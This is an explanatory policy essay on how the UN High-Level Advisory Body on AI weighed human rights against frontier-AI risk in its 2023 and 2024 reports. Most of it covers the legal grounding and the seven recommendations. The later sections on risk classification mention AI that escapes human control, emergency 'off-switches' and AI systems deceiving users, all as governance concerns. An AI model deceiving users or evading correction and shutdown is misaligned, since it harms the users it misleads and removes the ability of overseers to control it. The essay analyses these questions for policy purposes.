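# How the UN High-Level Advisory Body on AI balanced human rights and frontier risk in its 2024 report

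## What was the UN's advisory body on AI, and what was it asked to do?

The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence was a group of 39 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society. UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed them in October 2023 to recommend how the world's governments should govern AI together. They published an interim report in December 2023 and a final report in September 2024, both titled *Governing AI for Humanity*. Two of the final report's seven recommendations, for a scientific panel and for a regular dialogue on AI policy, led to new UN bodies.

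When the Advisory Body began work, people calling for AI governance disagreed about its main purpose. Some gave priority to protecting human rights from harms that AI systems were already causing, and others to preventing a catastrophe that more capable systems might cause later. Guterres had voiced both concerns during 2023, and he appointed people with each view to the body.

### The rights framing and the catastrophic-risk framing

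The rights framing starts from existing law and from harms that researchers and courts can already document. International human rights law, the treaties and customary rules that oblige states to respect, protect and fulfil human rights, still applies when an official hands a decision to software. If a biased system turns someone down for a job, or a faulty face match leads the police to the wrong door, that person's rights are already at stake, and the state owes them protection and a remedy now. Guterres (2023), in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, relayed the UN human rights chief's alarm at signs that AI can worsen bias and discrimination and give authoritarian governments stronger means of surveillance. On this view, a government that overlooks such cases to focus on hypothetical ones leaves the people least able to bear the harm to suffer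 it.

People who hold the catastrophic-risk framing give priority to harms too large or too permanent to repair. They worry chiefly about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Someone might use such a system to build a weapon of mass destruction, or people might lose the ability to reliably direct, correct or stop it. A legal remedy needs a claimant, a court and a working society, and a large enough disaster may leave none of these. So holders of this view want safeguards in place before the evidence is complete, because the first conclusive evidence could be the disaster itself. In May 2023 several hundred AI scientists and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement, published by the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

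These positions are logically compatible, since a government can ban discriminatory hiring software and inspect frontier laboratories in the same year. But they compete for ministers' limited attention and for limited negotiating time. On 12 June 2023, Guterres told reporters that the world must take the existential warnings seriously, but that generative AI must not distract it from the damage digital technology was already doing (*Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*). The UN AI Advisory Body's interim report also listed the choice between present and potential future harms among the trade-offs still under debate.

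The two positions also call for different institutions. Rights advocates look to courts, equality regulators and the UN's human rights machinery, which deal mostly with how people use a system and whom that use has harmed. Those worried about catastrophe want supervision of development itself, ideally before release. Reuters' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023) described a proposal from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, for an international body that could restrict deployment, vet compliance with safety standards and track the use of computing power. Each kind of institution would do little about the problems the other is meant to address, such as discrimination in lending or a system that nobody can switch off.

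Still, both camps distrust voluntary promises by companies, and both want outsiders to be able to examine systems that their makers keep closed. Both can support a ban on weapons that kill without human control, which Guterres called for in June and again in July. In June he named the possible removal of human agency as the central question about AI, a concern that applies to both an unaccountable welfare algorithm and a machine that escapes human control. He proposed to the Security Council that existing challenges be addressed while building the capacity to monitor and respond to future risks. Few people on either side would object to those aims, but they leave open which institution would do the work, what powers it would have, and what it would do first.

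### From the 2020 roadmap to the 2023 launch

Guterres announced the plan for an advisory body in 2020, before the debate about ChatGPT, in the UN's *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*, his response to an expert panel's proposals on digital policy. He wanted guidance on AI that would be "trustworthy, human-rights based, safe and sustainable" and would promote peace. A one-page UN summary, *Artificial Intelligence*, gave the proposed body three aims: to build global capacity to develop and use AI, to bring under-represented countries into the discussion, and to use AI for the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. The roadmap mentions safety, but the concerns around it are human rights and development. It named facial recognition and digital identification as technologies that must not erode human rights.

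By the summer of 2023, warnings about extinction had changed the debate about AI. At the June briefing, Guterres said he would create the advisory body after a UN development summit that September. In the same answer, he said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities and helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. Some AI executives had already proposed such an agency. Guterres liked the IAEA because it was a "very solid, knowledge-based institution" with some regulatory functions, though limited. He also said twice that only member states could create a similar agency for AI.

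Guterres used broader language in the Security Council five weeks later. He welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity and named three models for it: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The IAEA checks whether states keep their promises, the aviation organisation sets technical standards, and the climate panel assesses published science and has no power over anyone. The speech could therefore have encouraged both readers who wanted inspections of frontier laboratories and those who wanted an annual scientific report. He presented the advisory body as a first step and said it would report on the options by the end of the year.

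Guterres's emphasis had shifted again by the time he launched the advisory body in October. In his remarks, *Stressing Artificial Intelligence Could Power Extraordinary Progress for Humanity*, he listed disinformation, entrenched bias, surveillance, fraud and other violations of human rights, and warned that malicious use could threaten democracy, "without entering into a host of doomsday scenarios". He did not mention the IAEA. He asked the body for preliminary recommendations on international governance, a shared understanding of risks, and the opportunities AI offered for development. These would feed into negotiations on the Global Digital Compact, a digital policy agreement that member states were due to conclude at the UN's Summit of the Future in September 2024.

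### The terms of reference

The formal mandate is a single page, which the Advisory Body reprinted in both reports (it is annex B of the final one). It required a first report by 31 December 2023 with a high-level analysis of options for the international governance of AI. A second report, due by 31 August 2024, "may provide detailed recommendations" about what a new international agency would do, what form it would take and how soon it could be set up. The agency idea therefore survived into the mandate, but only as an option, and the Advisory Body eventually chose not to recommend an agency for the time being.

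Other clauses encouraged caution. The Advisory Body had to avoid duplicating existing forums, make use of existing UN entities, and "fully respect" current UN structures as well as national, regional and industry prerogatives. An inspectorate with powers over companies would have been hard to reconcile with those prerogatives. The body had one year, with a possible extension, and a small secretariat in the office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology, which depended on donor money from outside the regular UN budget.

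The terms of reference mention neither human rights nor catastrophic or existential risk. They require only a balance of expertise in "the risks and applications" of AI. The 2020 roadmap had emphasized rights, and the June 2023 briefing had partly emphasized existential danger, but the mandate prioritized neither. The members therefore largely decided for themselves how to balance the two in their reports.

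### The members

Under the terms of reference, the body had 38 members and a member secretary. Guterres chose them from nominations by member states and a public call for candidates. There were over 2,000 nominations, and the members came from 33 countries, according to the UN page *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's state secretary for digitalisation and AI, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google. Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, were co-rapporteurs.

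Some members had well-known public positions in the dispute. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype, had co-founded two organisations that work on extinction risks, the Future of Life Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had briefed the Security Council alongside Guterres in July 2023 and warned of a risk of human extinction from AI. Tallinn and Zeng had both signed the May 2023 statement. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, was known for audits in which she and her co-authors found racist and misogynistic material in the large datasets that companies use to train AI. Nighat Dad, a lawyer, founded Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, which supports people who face harassment online.

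Industry was well represented. Besides Manyika, the members included Mira Murati, chief technology officer of OpenAI during the body's term, and Natasha Crampton, who leads Microsoft's work on responsible AI. They had an obvious conflict of interest, because their employers were building or financing the systems that an agency with inspection powers would have inspected. But we can't infer from this which way they argued. Some company leaders had signed the extinction statement, and Guterres had remarked that the people at the front of AI development were the first to say regulation was needed, though it was "not clear what exactly some of them mean".

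The co-chairs' public comments on the interim report fit neither framing perfectly. In the UN press release *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023), Manyika spoke about AI's promise for science, health care and development, and Artigas asked for a global framework that would respect human rights and listen to everyone, "including the Global South". Neither mentioned catastrophe. The call to hear the Global South reflects a third concern, about who gets a say and who benefits, which recurs in both reports. The UN AI Advisory Body counted 118 countries that had joined none of seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, while seven countries had joined all of them.

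Members served in their personal capacity, so the text does not commit Google, OpenAI or any government. The 2020 roadmap had envisaged a body made up of member states, UN entities, companies and other institutions. Individuals could speak more freely but promise less. Both reports also carry a notice that they represent a "majority consensus", that no member need endorse every point, and that the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" (presumably meaning "unanimous"). Readers therefore can't infer that Birhane agreed with a passage about uncontrollable AI, or that a passage about discrimination reflects Tallinn's priorities. The Advisory Body listed its members without affiliations and did not attribute positions to them. Both reports describe broad agreement on a "global governance deficit" in AI, a conclusion that people could reach from any of the three concerns.

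### Eleven months of work

The members first met virtually on 27 October 2023, then in person in New York on 7–8 December, in Geneva on 11–13 March 2024 and in Singapore on 28–29 May. These dates come from the UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity*, a slide presentation that the secretariat prepared afterwards.

The interim report came out on 21 December, less than two months after the launch. It set out seven functions that global institutions would need to perform and five guiding principles, the fifth of which anchors AI governance in the UN Charter and international human rights law. The members put off choosing institutions until they had consulted more widely, and the public had until 31 March 2024 to comment.

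The body divided its work among five working groups: opportunities and enablers, risks and challenges, interoperability, alignment with norms and values, and international institutions. Ten themes applied across the groups. One covered human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and others covered subjects such as gender, culture and the future of work. No theme had frontier AI or safety in its name, so those questions fit best in the working group on risks.

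The UN AI Advisory Body consulted widely given how little time it had. It reported 18 "deep dives" on particular subjects with more than 500 expert participants, over 250 written submissions from more than 150 organisations and 100 individuals, and more than 40 engagements with governments, UN entities and other groups. Its itinerary for early 2024 included the Mila AI institute in Montreal, the Moscow State Institute of International Relations, an African Union dialogue, Silicon Valley and China. The UN technology envoy's office also ran two surveys for the members, one on opportunities with about 120 respondents and one on risks with 348.

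The list of deep dives gives some idea of how the advisory body spent its time. It has 19 dated entries, one more than the report's own count, on 15 subjects between late March and late May 2024. Peace and security had three sessions, while standards and agriculture had two each. The rule of law, human rights and democracy shared one session, the last of the series, although the sessions on children and on gender also dealt with groups whose rights are at issue. None of the titles refers to frontier AI or loss of control. Participants may well have raised these subjects under peace and security, or in the session on open-source models and the direction of the technology, and the members did report speaking with people who feared extinction.

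### The seven recommendations

The Advisory Body released the final report on 19 September 2024, a few weeks past its deadline and three days before the Summit of the Future adopted the Global Digital Compact. Its recommendations were:

1. **An international scientific panel on AI:** independent experts who would report each year on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties.
2. **A policy dialogue on AI governance:** twice-yearly meetings at the UN where governments and others would share good practice and information about serious incidents.
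3. **An AI standards exchange:** a register of definitions and technical standards, with a forum to evaluate them and find gaps.
4. **A capacity development network:** linked training centres that would offer expertise, computing power and data to officials, researchers and social entrepreneurs.
5. **A global fund for AI:** money and donated resources for countries that cannot otherwise obtain computing power, models and data.
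6. **A global AI data framework:** shared definitions, principles and model agreements for the data on which developers train AI.
7. **An AI office in the UN Secretariat:** a small staff, reporting to the Secretary-General, to support the other six proposals and coordinate the UN's work on AI.

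## How did the reports ground AI governance in international law and human rights?

The Advisory Body started from the position that international law already binds states when they use AI. On this view, new institutions would help apply and interpret existing duties, without anyone having to write a new code of rights from scratch. The *UN Secretary-General’s AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023) states this position near the start, where it calls the UN's existing norms "applicable to AI". It includes among these norms the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict). The final report singles out human rights law as the most important.

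### The legal claim

The members gave the reasoning only a few lines in each report. There is more of it in the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024), which a working group of UN agencies wrote partly to inform the Advisory Body. With the steps filled in, the argument is:

1. States have ratified human rights treaties, and these bind them. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects privacy, free expression and fair trials, among other things. A sister covenant on economic, social and cultural rights covers matters such as health, work and social security.
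2. The treaties are mostly about what happens to people and seldom about the tools involved, so a state's duties stay the same when it uses software.
3. The duty has three parts. A state must respect rights in its own conduct, protect people from abuse by others (including companies), and fulfil rights through laws and services.
4. So the law is already in force, and the unfinished work is to apply it. Someone has to decide, for instance, what a fair trial requires when a judge sees a risk score that nobody in the courtroom can explain.

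The UN AI Advisory Body found in its final report that remedies for harm from AI were mostly absent and that compliance "rests on voluntarism". Both are enforcement problems that a new list of rights would not solve.

This is orthodox international law, but it covers less than it may seem to. A treaty binds only the states that have joined it. Of the two leading AI powers, the United States has not ratified the covenant on economic and social rights, and China has signed but not ratified the one on civil and political rights. The treaties also bind states, not the companies that build nearly all frontier systems. A general right to privacy does not specify how long a shop may keep its customers' face scans, so two governments can agree that the right applies and still set very different limits.

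### Guiding principle 5

The wording of guiding principle 5 differs between the reports only in capital letters and abbreviations. In both, AI governance "should be anchored" in the UN Charter, human rights law and other commitments that states have made, such as the Sustainable Development Goals. The members wrote "must" in two of the other principles and "should" in this one, though nothing suggests that they considered the difference important.

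Principle 5 combines the Charter and the treaties, which bind states, with the development goals, which are political targets that no court can enforce. A government that used AI both to forecast harvests and to track dissidents could therefore claim to be following part of the principle. The members did not say which commitment should prevail if two of them conflict.

The explanation of the principle did change. In the interim report, two paragraphs follow the principle, mostly about the UN's suitability for considering AI's many effects and the need to involve member states and give UN agencies resources. They name no human rights treaty. In the final report, the UN AI Advisory Body replaced them with box 7, a summary of the feedback on all five principles. According to the box, principle 5 drew the strongest support in the consultations from every type of participant, including governments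 and companies. The members themselves then concluded that human rights must be "at the centre of AI governance", and added that this commitment applied to every recommendation in the report.

The Advisory Body published no count of the responses, so the size of principle 5's lead is unknown. A government could also endorse the principle while opposing every new institution that might put it into practice. In its feedback on the Advisory Body's interim report, the US government said that UN work on AI should rest on long-recognised human rights frameworks, and it welcomed the report's affirmation of them. It also called proposals for any new panel, fund, partnership or mechanism premature, because existing UN agencies could do the work. The claim that the law already applies even helps a government that takes this position, since it suggests that little is missing.

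Many other participants asked for ways to hold developers and users to account for discriminatory systems. Some international and civil society organisations asked for a new entity with "muscle and teeth".

Several ideas in the interim report of December 2023 would have partly answered them. One was to spread the use of human rights impact assessments, in which a developer works out before release whose rights a system could affect. The UN AI Advisory Body thought this might need an international agreement. Another was for states to report on AI as they do to the Universal Periodic Review, a UN process in which governments examine each other's human rights records. A third was a scheme for verifying that AI systems comply with international law, which the members expected to take three years to set up. None of these is among the seven recommendations in the final report of September 2024,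 so its proposals for enforcing human rights were weaker than the interim report's, even though its language about those rights was stronger.

### Which laws already apply

In figure 9 of the final report, the UN AI Advisory Body mapped UN-related documents relevant to AI. It counted 27 instruments that may apply to AI, 23 of them binding. Nearly all the binding texts are older than the current wave of AI and do not mention AI. Another 29 documents deal specifically with AI, but none are binding. The best known is the Recommendation on the Ethics of AI from UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, which all 193 of its members at the time adopted in 2021.

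The 23 binding instruments are more varied than a reader of principle 5 might expect. Six are human rights treaties in the usual sense: the two covenants, and the conventions on racial discrimination, discrimination against women, torture, and the rights of the child. Another six are labour conventions. The rest are four trade agreements, four treaties on copyright and patents, two instruments on weapons, and the annexes to the convention on civil aviation. So nearly half of the binding instruments on the map have purposes other than protecting human rights or workers, and some protect companies. An exporter might use a trade agreement to resist a foreign regulator who wants to see its source code, although a copyright treaty might also help an illustrator whose work a developer has copied.

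The numbers are rough. They come from a survey in which UN agencies named the instruments they considered relevant. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination cautioned that its paper was not a legal classification. The figure leaves the Chemical Weapons Convention and a World Trade Organization agreement on customs procedures unmarked, although both bind the states that have joined them. It also omits the convention on the rights of people with disabilities, which the later edition of the white paper includes.

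The members used the map mainly to argue that UN agencies had each responded to AI within their own fields, without an overall strategy, and that a common basis in international law could help align them. They noted that the binding instruments "will require interpretation as they pertain to AI", but did not say at that point who should interpret them.

Footnote 27, which accompanies the proposal for a policy dialogue, has a longer list with more legal detail. It includes all nine of the UN's core human rights treaties, the Genocide Convention, the Geneva Conventions (unusually, listed under human rights law), the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and several environmental agreements. It also includes the precautionary principle, the idea in environmental law that scientific uncertainty does not excuse a failure to act against serious harm. The members had already applied that idea to AI in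 the interim report, arguing that uncertainty about risks should not lead to "governance paralysis".

This matters for the balance between human rights and frontier risk because international law covers more than human rights. Disarmament treaties exist to prevent mass killing, and the precautionary principle resembles the arguments of people who worry about catastrophe from frontier AI. But neither the figure nor the footnote deals specifically with loss of control. A lawyer could argue that the right to life obliges a state to guard against an uncontrollable system, just as it must guard against other foreseeable threats to life. The Advisory Body did not draw that link in either list, or match any treaty article to a particular use of AI.

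### Rights as a compass for choosing risks

Paragraph 95 of the final report gives human rights law a specific role in the work of the proposed scientific panel. International law, including human rights law, would be a "compass for defining pertinent risks". The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination had similarly argued, at more length, that human rights law defines the harms governments should address and can therefore help them set priorities. If the panel had to choose between studying errors in automated asylum decisions and the cost of AI-written spam, for example, it could ask which threatens something that states have already promised to protect. This is similar in spirit to the reports' vulnerability-based approach, which sorts risks by who or what could be harmed.

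Human rights law is more useful for identifying harms than for ranking them. It can cover frontier risk, because almost any catastrophe would violate the right to life on an enormous scale. But it has no method for comparing discrimination that is sure to affect thousands of job applicants with a small chance that millions of people will die. A panel guided by human rights law would need another way to make that comparison. In practice, it might drift towards well-documented harms with identifiable victims, since courts and UN human rights bodies mostly deal with those. Whether that would be a flaw depends on which framing one holds.

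The law is weaker still on companies. In paragraph 79 the UN AI Advisory Body pointed to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuse by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect rights, and victims should have access to a remedy. A company meets its responsibility chiefly through due diligence, which means looking for harm its business could do, preventing or reducing it, and reporting on the results. The principles are not a treaty, so they bind a company only where national law requires it to follow them.

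The members mentioned them in a single sentence, as experience the UN could use when it engages with the private sector. They did not propose making due diligence compulsory for AI developers. That is a large gap by their own account, because they also wrote that leading AI companies often have more direct influence over how people use their systems than most countries acting alone. The members had been firmer in the interim report, where they said under guiding principle 2 that self-regulation would not be enough and that states needed to enforce binding norms.

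### Rights in the seven recommendations

If rights are at the centre of all seven recommendations, the mandates of the proposed institutions should mention them, and three do. The policy dialogue would share good practice, and the capacity network would train officials, in ways that foster development "while furthering respect, protection and fulfilment of all human rights". This phrase, identical in both mandates, states a purpose but provides no test for good practice and no response to a government's bad practice. The United Nations' *UN Secretary-General’s High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024), the press release for the final report, likewise described the dialogue as "rooted in human rights" without specifying what would follow from that.

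The third mandate, for the global AI data framework, is more concrete, and here a concern for rights would change what the institution does. It calls for common standards on where training data comes from and how developers use it, so that accountability can be "rights-based" across borders. With such standards, a photographer or a hospital patient might be able to find out that a developer had used their data. Finding this out is usually the first obstacle to a complaint.

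But the UN AI Advisory Body limited the framework in paragraph 175. It would create no new data rights, would leave national and regional data protection law alone, and would not "prescribe how existing rights apply internationally". This last limit is hard to reconcile with the Advisory Body's main legal claim. If existing law applies to AI and mostly needs interpretation, someone has to settle how a right applies across borders. The limit is probably political, since governments disagree sharply about data protection and would resist a UN body that told them what their laws mean. The members expected the framework to produce model contracts and technical arrangements instead of binding law. As a safeguard, they said it should be designed to stop commercial or other interests from capturing it and undermining the protection of rights.

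Human rights are missing from the mandates of two more institutions, the scientific panel and the standards exchange, but they appear in the explanations of both. The members observed that technical bodies often write AI standards without considering human rights, and called this a gap to close. For example, a standard for testing a hiring system might measure its average accuracy but ignore whether it makes more mistakes about women. An exchange that acted on this observation would look for such omissions, although its mandate is only to identify gaps in general.

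In explaining the policy dialogue, the members listed the "application of human rights law to novel use cases" among possible workshop topics. This comes closest of anything in the seven recommendations to providing a place for interpreting the law, but it is one optional topic among several.

Human rights have almost no role in the remaining proposals, the global fund and the AI office. The fund's mandate does not make its money conditional on recipients respecting human rights. The UN AI Advisory Body listed first-year tasks for the office in box 15, and none mentions human rights. The first topic it suggested for the policy dialogue was risk thresholds and safety frameworks, which is closer to the concerns of people worried about catastrophic risk.

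The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, the UN's main human rights secretariat, would have had a modest part in these proposals and led none of them. It could lend staff to the AI office, as could agencies such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, and advise the policy dialogue on accountability under existing norms. It should also be "involved" in developing the standards exchange. The members suggested that four standards organisations jointly lead the first standards summit and that a trade law commission could start work on the data framework. They named the telecommunication union, UNESCO and the UN's trade and development body for the committee that would steer the UN's early work on AI, but left the human rights office among unnamed "other relevant" entities.

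### An example: policing software sold abroad

Suppose a company in one country sells predictive policing software to a police force in another. The software is trained on past arrests, and commanders use its predictions to decide where to send patrols. If officers have long patrolled a minority district more heavily than others, its residents will be overrepresented in the arrest records. Commanders following the predictions will then send more patrols there, and those patrols will make more arrests, which will be used to train the next version.

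Both of the Advisory Body's reports list predictive policing as a threat to the presumption of innocence. That right, in article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, protects people charged with a crime, so it is an awkward fit when police use predictions to plan patrols and no one has been charged. The stronger objections are probably based on equality before the law (article 26), privacy (article 17) and the International Convention on the Elimination of All Forms of Racial Discrimination. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination noted that the committee overseeing that convention issued guidance in 2020 on racial profiling by police, including recommendations about AI. Some official interpretation therefore already exists for cases like this.

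The buying state has the greatest obligations, if it has joined these treaties. It must not let its police discriminate, with or without software, so it needs to test the program before relying on it and keep checking the results. If officers wrongly stop someone because of the program's output, the state must give that person an effective remedy, and protecting the vendor's trade secrets would not be a good reason to withhold it.

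The selling state's duties are less clear. It must protect people within its jurisdiction from abuse by companies, but lawyers disagree about how far this duty extends to people in other countries. Under the UN Guiding Principles, states do not generally have to regulate what their companies do abroad, though they may.

The company is responsible for carrying out due diligence. Before the sale, it should find out how the police intend to use the program and whom this could harm. It should reduce that harm or, if it can't, refuse the contract. It should also help repair any damage it contributes to. Courts will enforce these responsibilities only if a national law requires the company to meet them.

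The proposed institutions could all do something useful, within limits:

| Proposed institution | What it could do about the software | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Review the evidence on whether such programs predict crime or repeat past bias | It would assess research and would not investigate a particular police force |
| Policy dialogue | Hold a workshop on how human rights law applies to predictive policing | States would choose which incidents to report |
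| Standards exchange | Record agreed definitions of fairness and point out missing tests for biased errors | Police forces and vendors could ignore the standards |
| Capacity network | Train officials to question vendors and put safeguards into contracts | It would reach only governments that want the training |
| Global fund | Pay for testing tools that a poorer country could not afford | Its mandate has no human rights condition |
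| Data framework | Set standards for disclosing that a program learned from arrest records | It would not settle how privacy rights apply across borders |
| AI office | Put the government in touch with the UN human rights office | It would have no authority over states or companies |

The dialogue has a serious limit. States would share incidents that had stretched or exceeded their agencies' capacity to respond. This criterion fits a cyberattack or a runaway system fairly well, but it does not fit a police force that discriminates using software that works as designed. The government responsible would also have good reason not to report the discrimination.

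None of the seven institutions could examine the program, block the sale or hear a complaint from the person officers stopped. That person would have to go to a national court, and then perhaps to a UN committee that oversees one of the treaties, if the state has accepted that committee's complaints procedure. This is consistent with the claim that existing law covers AI. But the committees would need technical help to judge a case about software, and none of the recommendations would provide it.

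### Autonomous weapons

The UN AI Advisory Body asked for new law on one subject, autonomous weapons. In box 3 of its final report, it noted that 120 states supported a treaty on these weapons. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross had both called for governments to finish negotiating one by 2026, and the Advisory Body urged states to follow up on that call. Its members also considered it essential to identify "clear red lines", meaning uses that states would prohibit outright, such as relying on AI to "select and engage targets autonomously".

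In the interim report, the UN AI Advisory Body drew a narrower red line, at machines that target and harm human beings. The final wording covers targets of any kind, so read literally, it would prohibit the automatic guns that some navies have used for decades to shoot down incoming missiles. The members probably did not intend this, since in the same box they objected specifically to automating "kill decisions".

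The members based part of their case on existing humanitarian law, which requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military gain. They feared that military AI would erode these rules. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also obliges the states that have joined it to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. The members wanted states to build on this by requiring manufacturers, by contract, to carry out their own legal and technical reviews. They also asked for controls on military AI until it is decommissioned, to keep it from criminals and terrorists.

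No treaty explicitly requires a human being to make the decision to kill. The members described autonomous targeting as one of the "unlawful use cases" while supporting negotiations on a new treaty, so it's unclear whether they thought current law already prohibits it. Supporters of a treaty can believe that existing rules imply a ban if they also think armies will ignore it until governments write it down.

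Both camps could support this passage, one of the few places where the Advisory Body demanded a prohibition. But it appears in a box rather than among the seven recommendations, and the members wanted the proposed AI office to focus on civilian uses.

The UN AI Advisory Body's interim report noted that states were already discussing autonomous weapons under an existing treaty on conventional weapons. Those talks have run in Geneva since 2014 and proceed by consensus, so any participating state can block a text. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules. An expert group received a mandate to formulate elements of an instrument, but governments left open whether it would be legally binding. If it is not, the Advisory Body's most specific legal demand will result in another advisory document about AI, in addition to the 29 the body had already counted.

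## How did the reports classify AI risks, and where did loss of control fall?

The members singled out autonomous weapons as a dangerous technology, but sorted most other risks by who or what might be harmed, which they called a vulnerability-based approach. This approach works well for harms to identifiable people but poorly for loss of control, because that danger comes from how a system behaves and could reach everyone. The interim report of December 2023 included a direct statement about uncontrollable AI, while the final report of September 2024 mentions the subject mainly in footnotes, boxes and a passage about other people's fears.

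### The interim report's lenses on risk

In its interim report, the UN AI Advisory Body considered several ways to classify AI risks before choosing one. Some risks come from the technical limits of AI systems. A model may be biased or may "hallucinate" (produce fluent falsehoods) without anyone intending harm. Other risks come from misuse, such as when a government floods another country's election with fake videos. The members described these risks as "more a product of humans than AI".

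They also considered how people and machines interact. For example, a doctor might trust a program's diagnosis over her own and, after some years, lose the skill to check it. This perspective also covers effects across a society, such as lost jobs and changes to family life when more of people's contact with each other goes through software. The last perspective was vulnerability, which starts from the people and institutions that AI could harm.

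Technical limits, misuse and human-machine interaction are causes of risk, and sorting by cause gives some idea of who could fix a problem. A developer can correct a biased model, for example, while the police have to deal with a fraudster. A risk with any of these causes can also be classified by who is vulnerable to it, so a biased hiring program counts both as a technical failure and as a harm to the applicants it rejects.

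The members put loss of control in a separate paragraph on "larger safety issues". It could instead have gone under technical limits, since developers can't yet guarantee that a system will do what they intend, or under human-machine interaction, since people may hand over more control than they can take back.

### Uncontrollable AI in the interim report

Paragraph 29 is mostly about weapons and surveillance, including autonomous targeting, a possible arms race, and police use of live facial recognition and similar tools. Only its last sentence deals with loss of control. The UN AI Advisory Body noted that people worried about "uncontrollable or uncontainable AI" and thought it might even become "an existential threat to humanity". In brackets, the members added that people disagree about whether and how to assess such threats.

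The risk chapter contains nothing else on existential danger. The members reported the concern without endorsing or dismissing it, and they did not explain how people might lose control or how soon.

The members were more forthright later, in paragraph 70, where they explained why the world needs a way to monitor AI risks and respond to emergencies. They wrote in their own voice that nobody could rule out "rogue AI escaping control", which might bring even greater dangers. They also warned that AI models could make weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. The members suggested modelling the response on how central banks watch for weaknesses across the whole financial system as well as in single banks.

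A table in the interim report lists 15 tasks for international institutions, two of which directly concern frontier AI. One is to rate existing and upcoming models on a scale from low or no risk to "untenable". The other is to maintain an emergency response capacity, including "off-switches". The members thought institutions could begin the ratings within a year, but expected the emergency response capacity to take more than three years. Neither task is among the seven recommendations in the final report.

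The interim report included an alternative to the vulnerability-based approach, which was to classify risk by rating models on what they can do, but the members never developed it. They also asked readers what should trigger a red line for AI and how anyone would enforce one.

### From what the risk is to who bears it

Both reports say that a comprehensive list of AI risks "for all time is a fool's errand". The members reasoned that AI is used almost everywhere and changes quickly, so any list would soon be out of date. They thought it more useful to consider "vulnerable communities and the commons", the commons being resources that everyone shares, such as a stable climate.

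The UN AI Advisory Body preferred this approach among several in its interim report, and it is the only one the members set out in the final report. In paragraph 26, they argued that managing risk takes more than listing or ranking hazards. They said policymakers should move from the "what" of a risk (their example was "risk to safety") to who is at risk and where, and then to who should be accountable.

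For face recognition, for example, a conventional list would have an entry for inaccurate matches. Someone who starts from vulnerability might ask whose faces the program gets wrong most often, and in which cities police make arrests on a match alone. The next step would be to decide what the police force and the vendor each owe to a person arrested by mistake. Unlike an entry for inaccuracy, this approach gives several institutions something to do.

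The members used children as their example in box 5 of the final report. The box groups hazards that a technical classification would list separately, including addictive design, weak privacy protection and content that suits only English speakers. It also includes specific measures that participants discussed in the consultations, such as mandatory assessments of how an AI system affects children. An education ministry could use the box more easily than a general list of model failures.

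In paragraph 30 the members also made a political argument for inclusive representation in the scientific panel and the policy dialogue. People in different places face different risks, so a group drawn from a few rich countries might overlook what worries everyone else. The vulnerability-based approach therefore suited the members' wider complaint that most countries have no part in AI governance.

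The "fool's errand" argument is weaker than it sounds because it applies only to a list "for all time", which few people want. Air accident investigators have never had a complete list of the ways an aircraft can fail, but adding to the list they have makes flying safer. The members themselves proposed that the scientific panel survey AI risks every year, which would amount to a regularly revised list.

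Their alternative was also a list, with 21 entries in Box 4 of the final report. Several entries, such as "power concentration" and "overuse of AI", describe hazards without identifying who is vulnerable. In the interim report, the members had promised to develop their first version into a "risk assessment framework", but the final version is a longer, rearranged table. They left a "global governance risk taxonomy" to the proposed AI office as a task for its first year.

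### Frontier hazards in box 4

Box 4 sorts risks under four headings: individuals, politics and society, the economy, and the environment. Each entry names something that AI could damage, usually with examples in brackets. The main hazards that people associate with frontier AI would fall as follows:

| Hazard | Closest entry in box 4 | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | Individuals: physical and mental integrity, health, safety and security | The examples include "interaction with" chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear systems |
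| Terrorists use AI to plan attacks | Politics and society: international and national security | The entry names terrorism |
| AI speeds up a military crisis | Politics and society: international and national security | The entry names escalation of conflict |
| An AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down a power grid | Economy: stability of financial systems, critical infrastructure and institutions | The entry names what would fail, but not the attack |
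| An AI system deceives its users | Individuals: human dignity, value or agency | The entry names deception, apparently as a wrong done to one person |
| A few companies control the most capable systems | Economy: power concentration | The entry names this directly |
| Nobody can correct or stop an AI system | Individuals: human dignity, value or agency | The nearest example is "loss of human autonomy" |

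In some ways the final table covers frontier hazards better than the interim one. The members added terrorism, escalation of conflict and loss of human autonomy. They also replaced an odd reference to nuclear, biological and chemical "defence" with one to "systems".

But the placement makes it hard to see how much these hazards differ in scale. The entry that covers biological weapons also covers loneliness, self-driving cars and access to health care. They are grouped together because all of them can affect a person's health, but only biological weapons could kill millions of people in a single event. The phrase "interaction with" is also vague. It could refer to a chatbot that helps someone grow a pathogen or to software inside a nuclear command system, and governments would need quite different safeguards for each.

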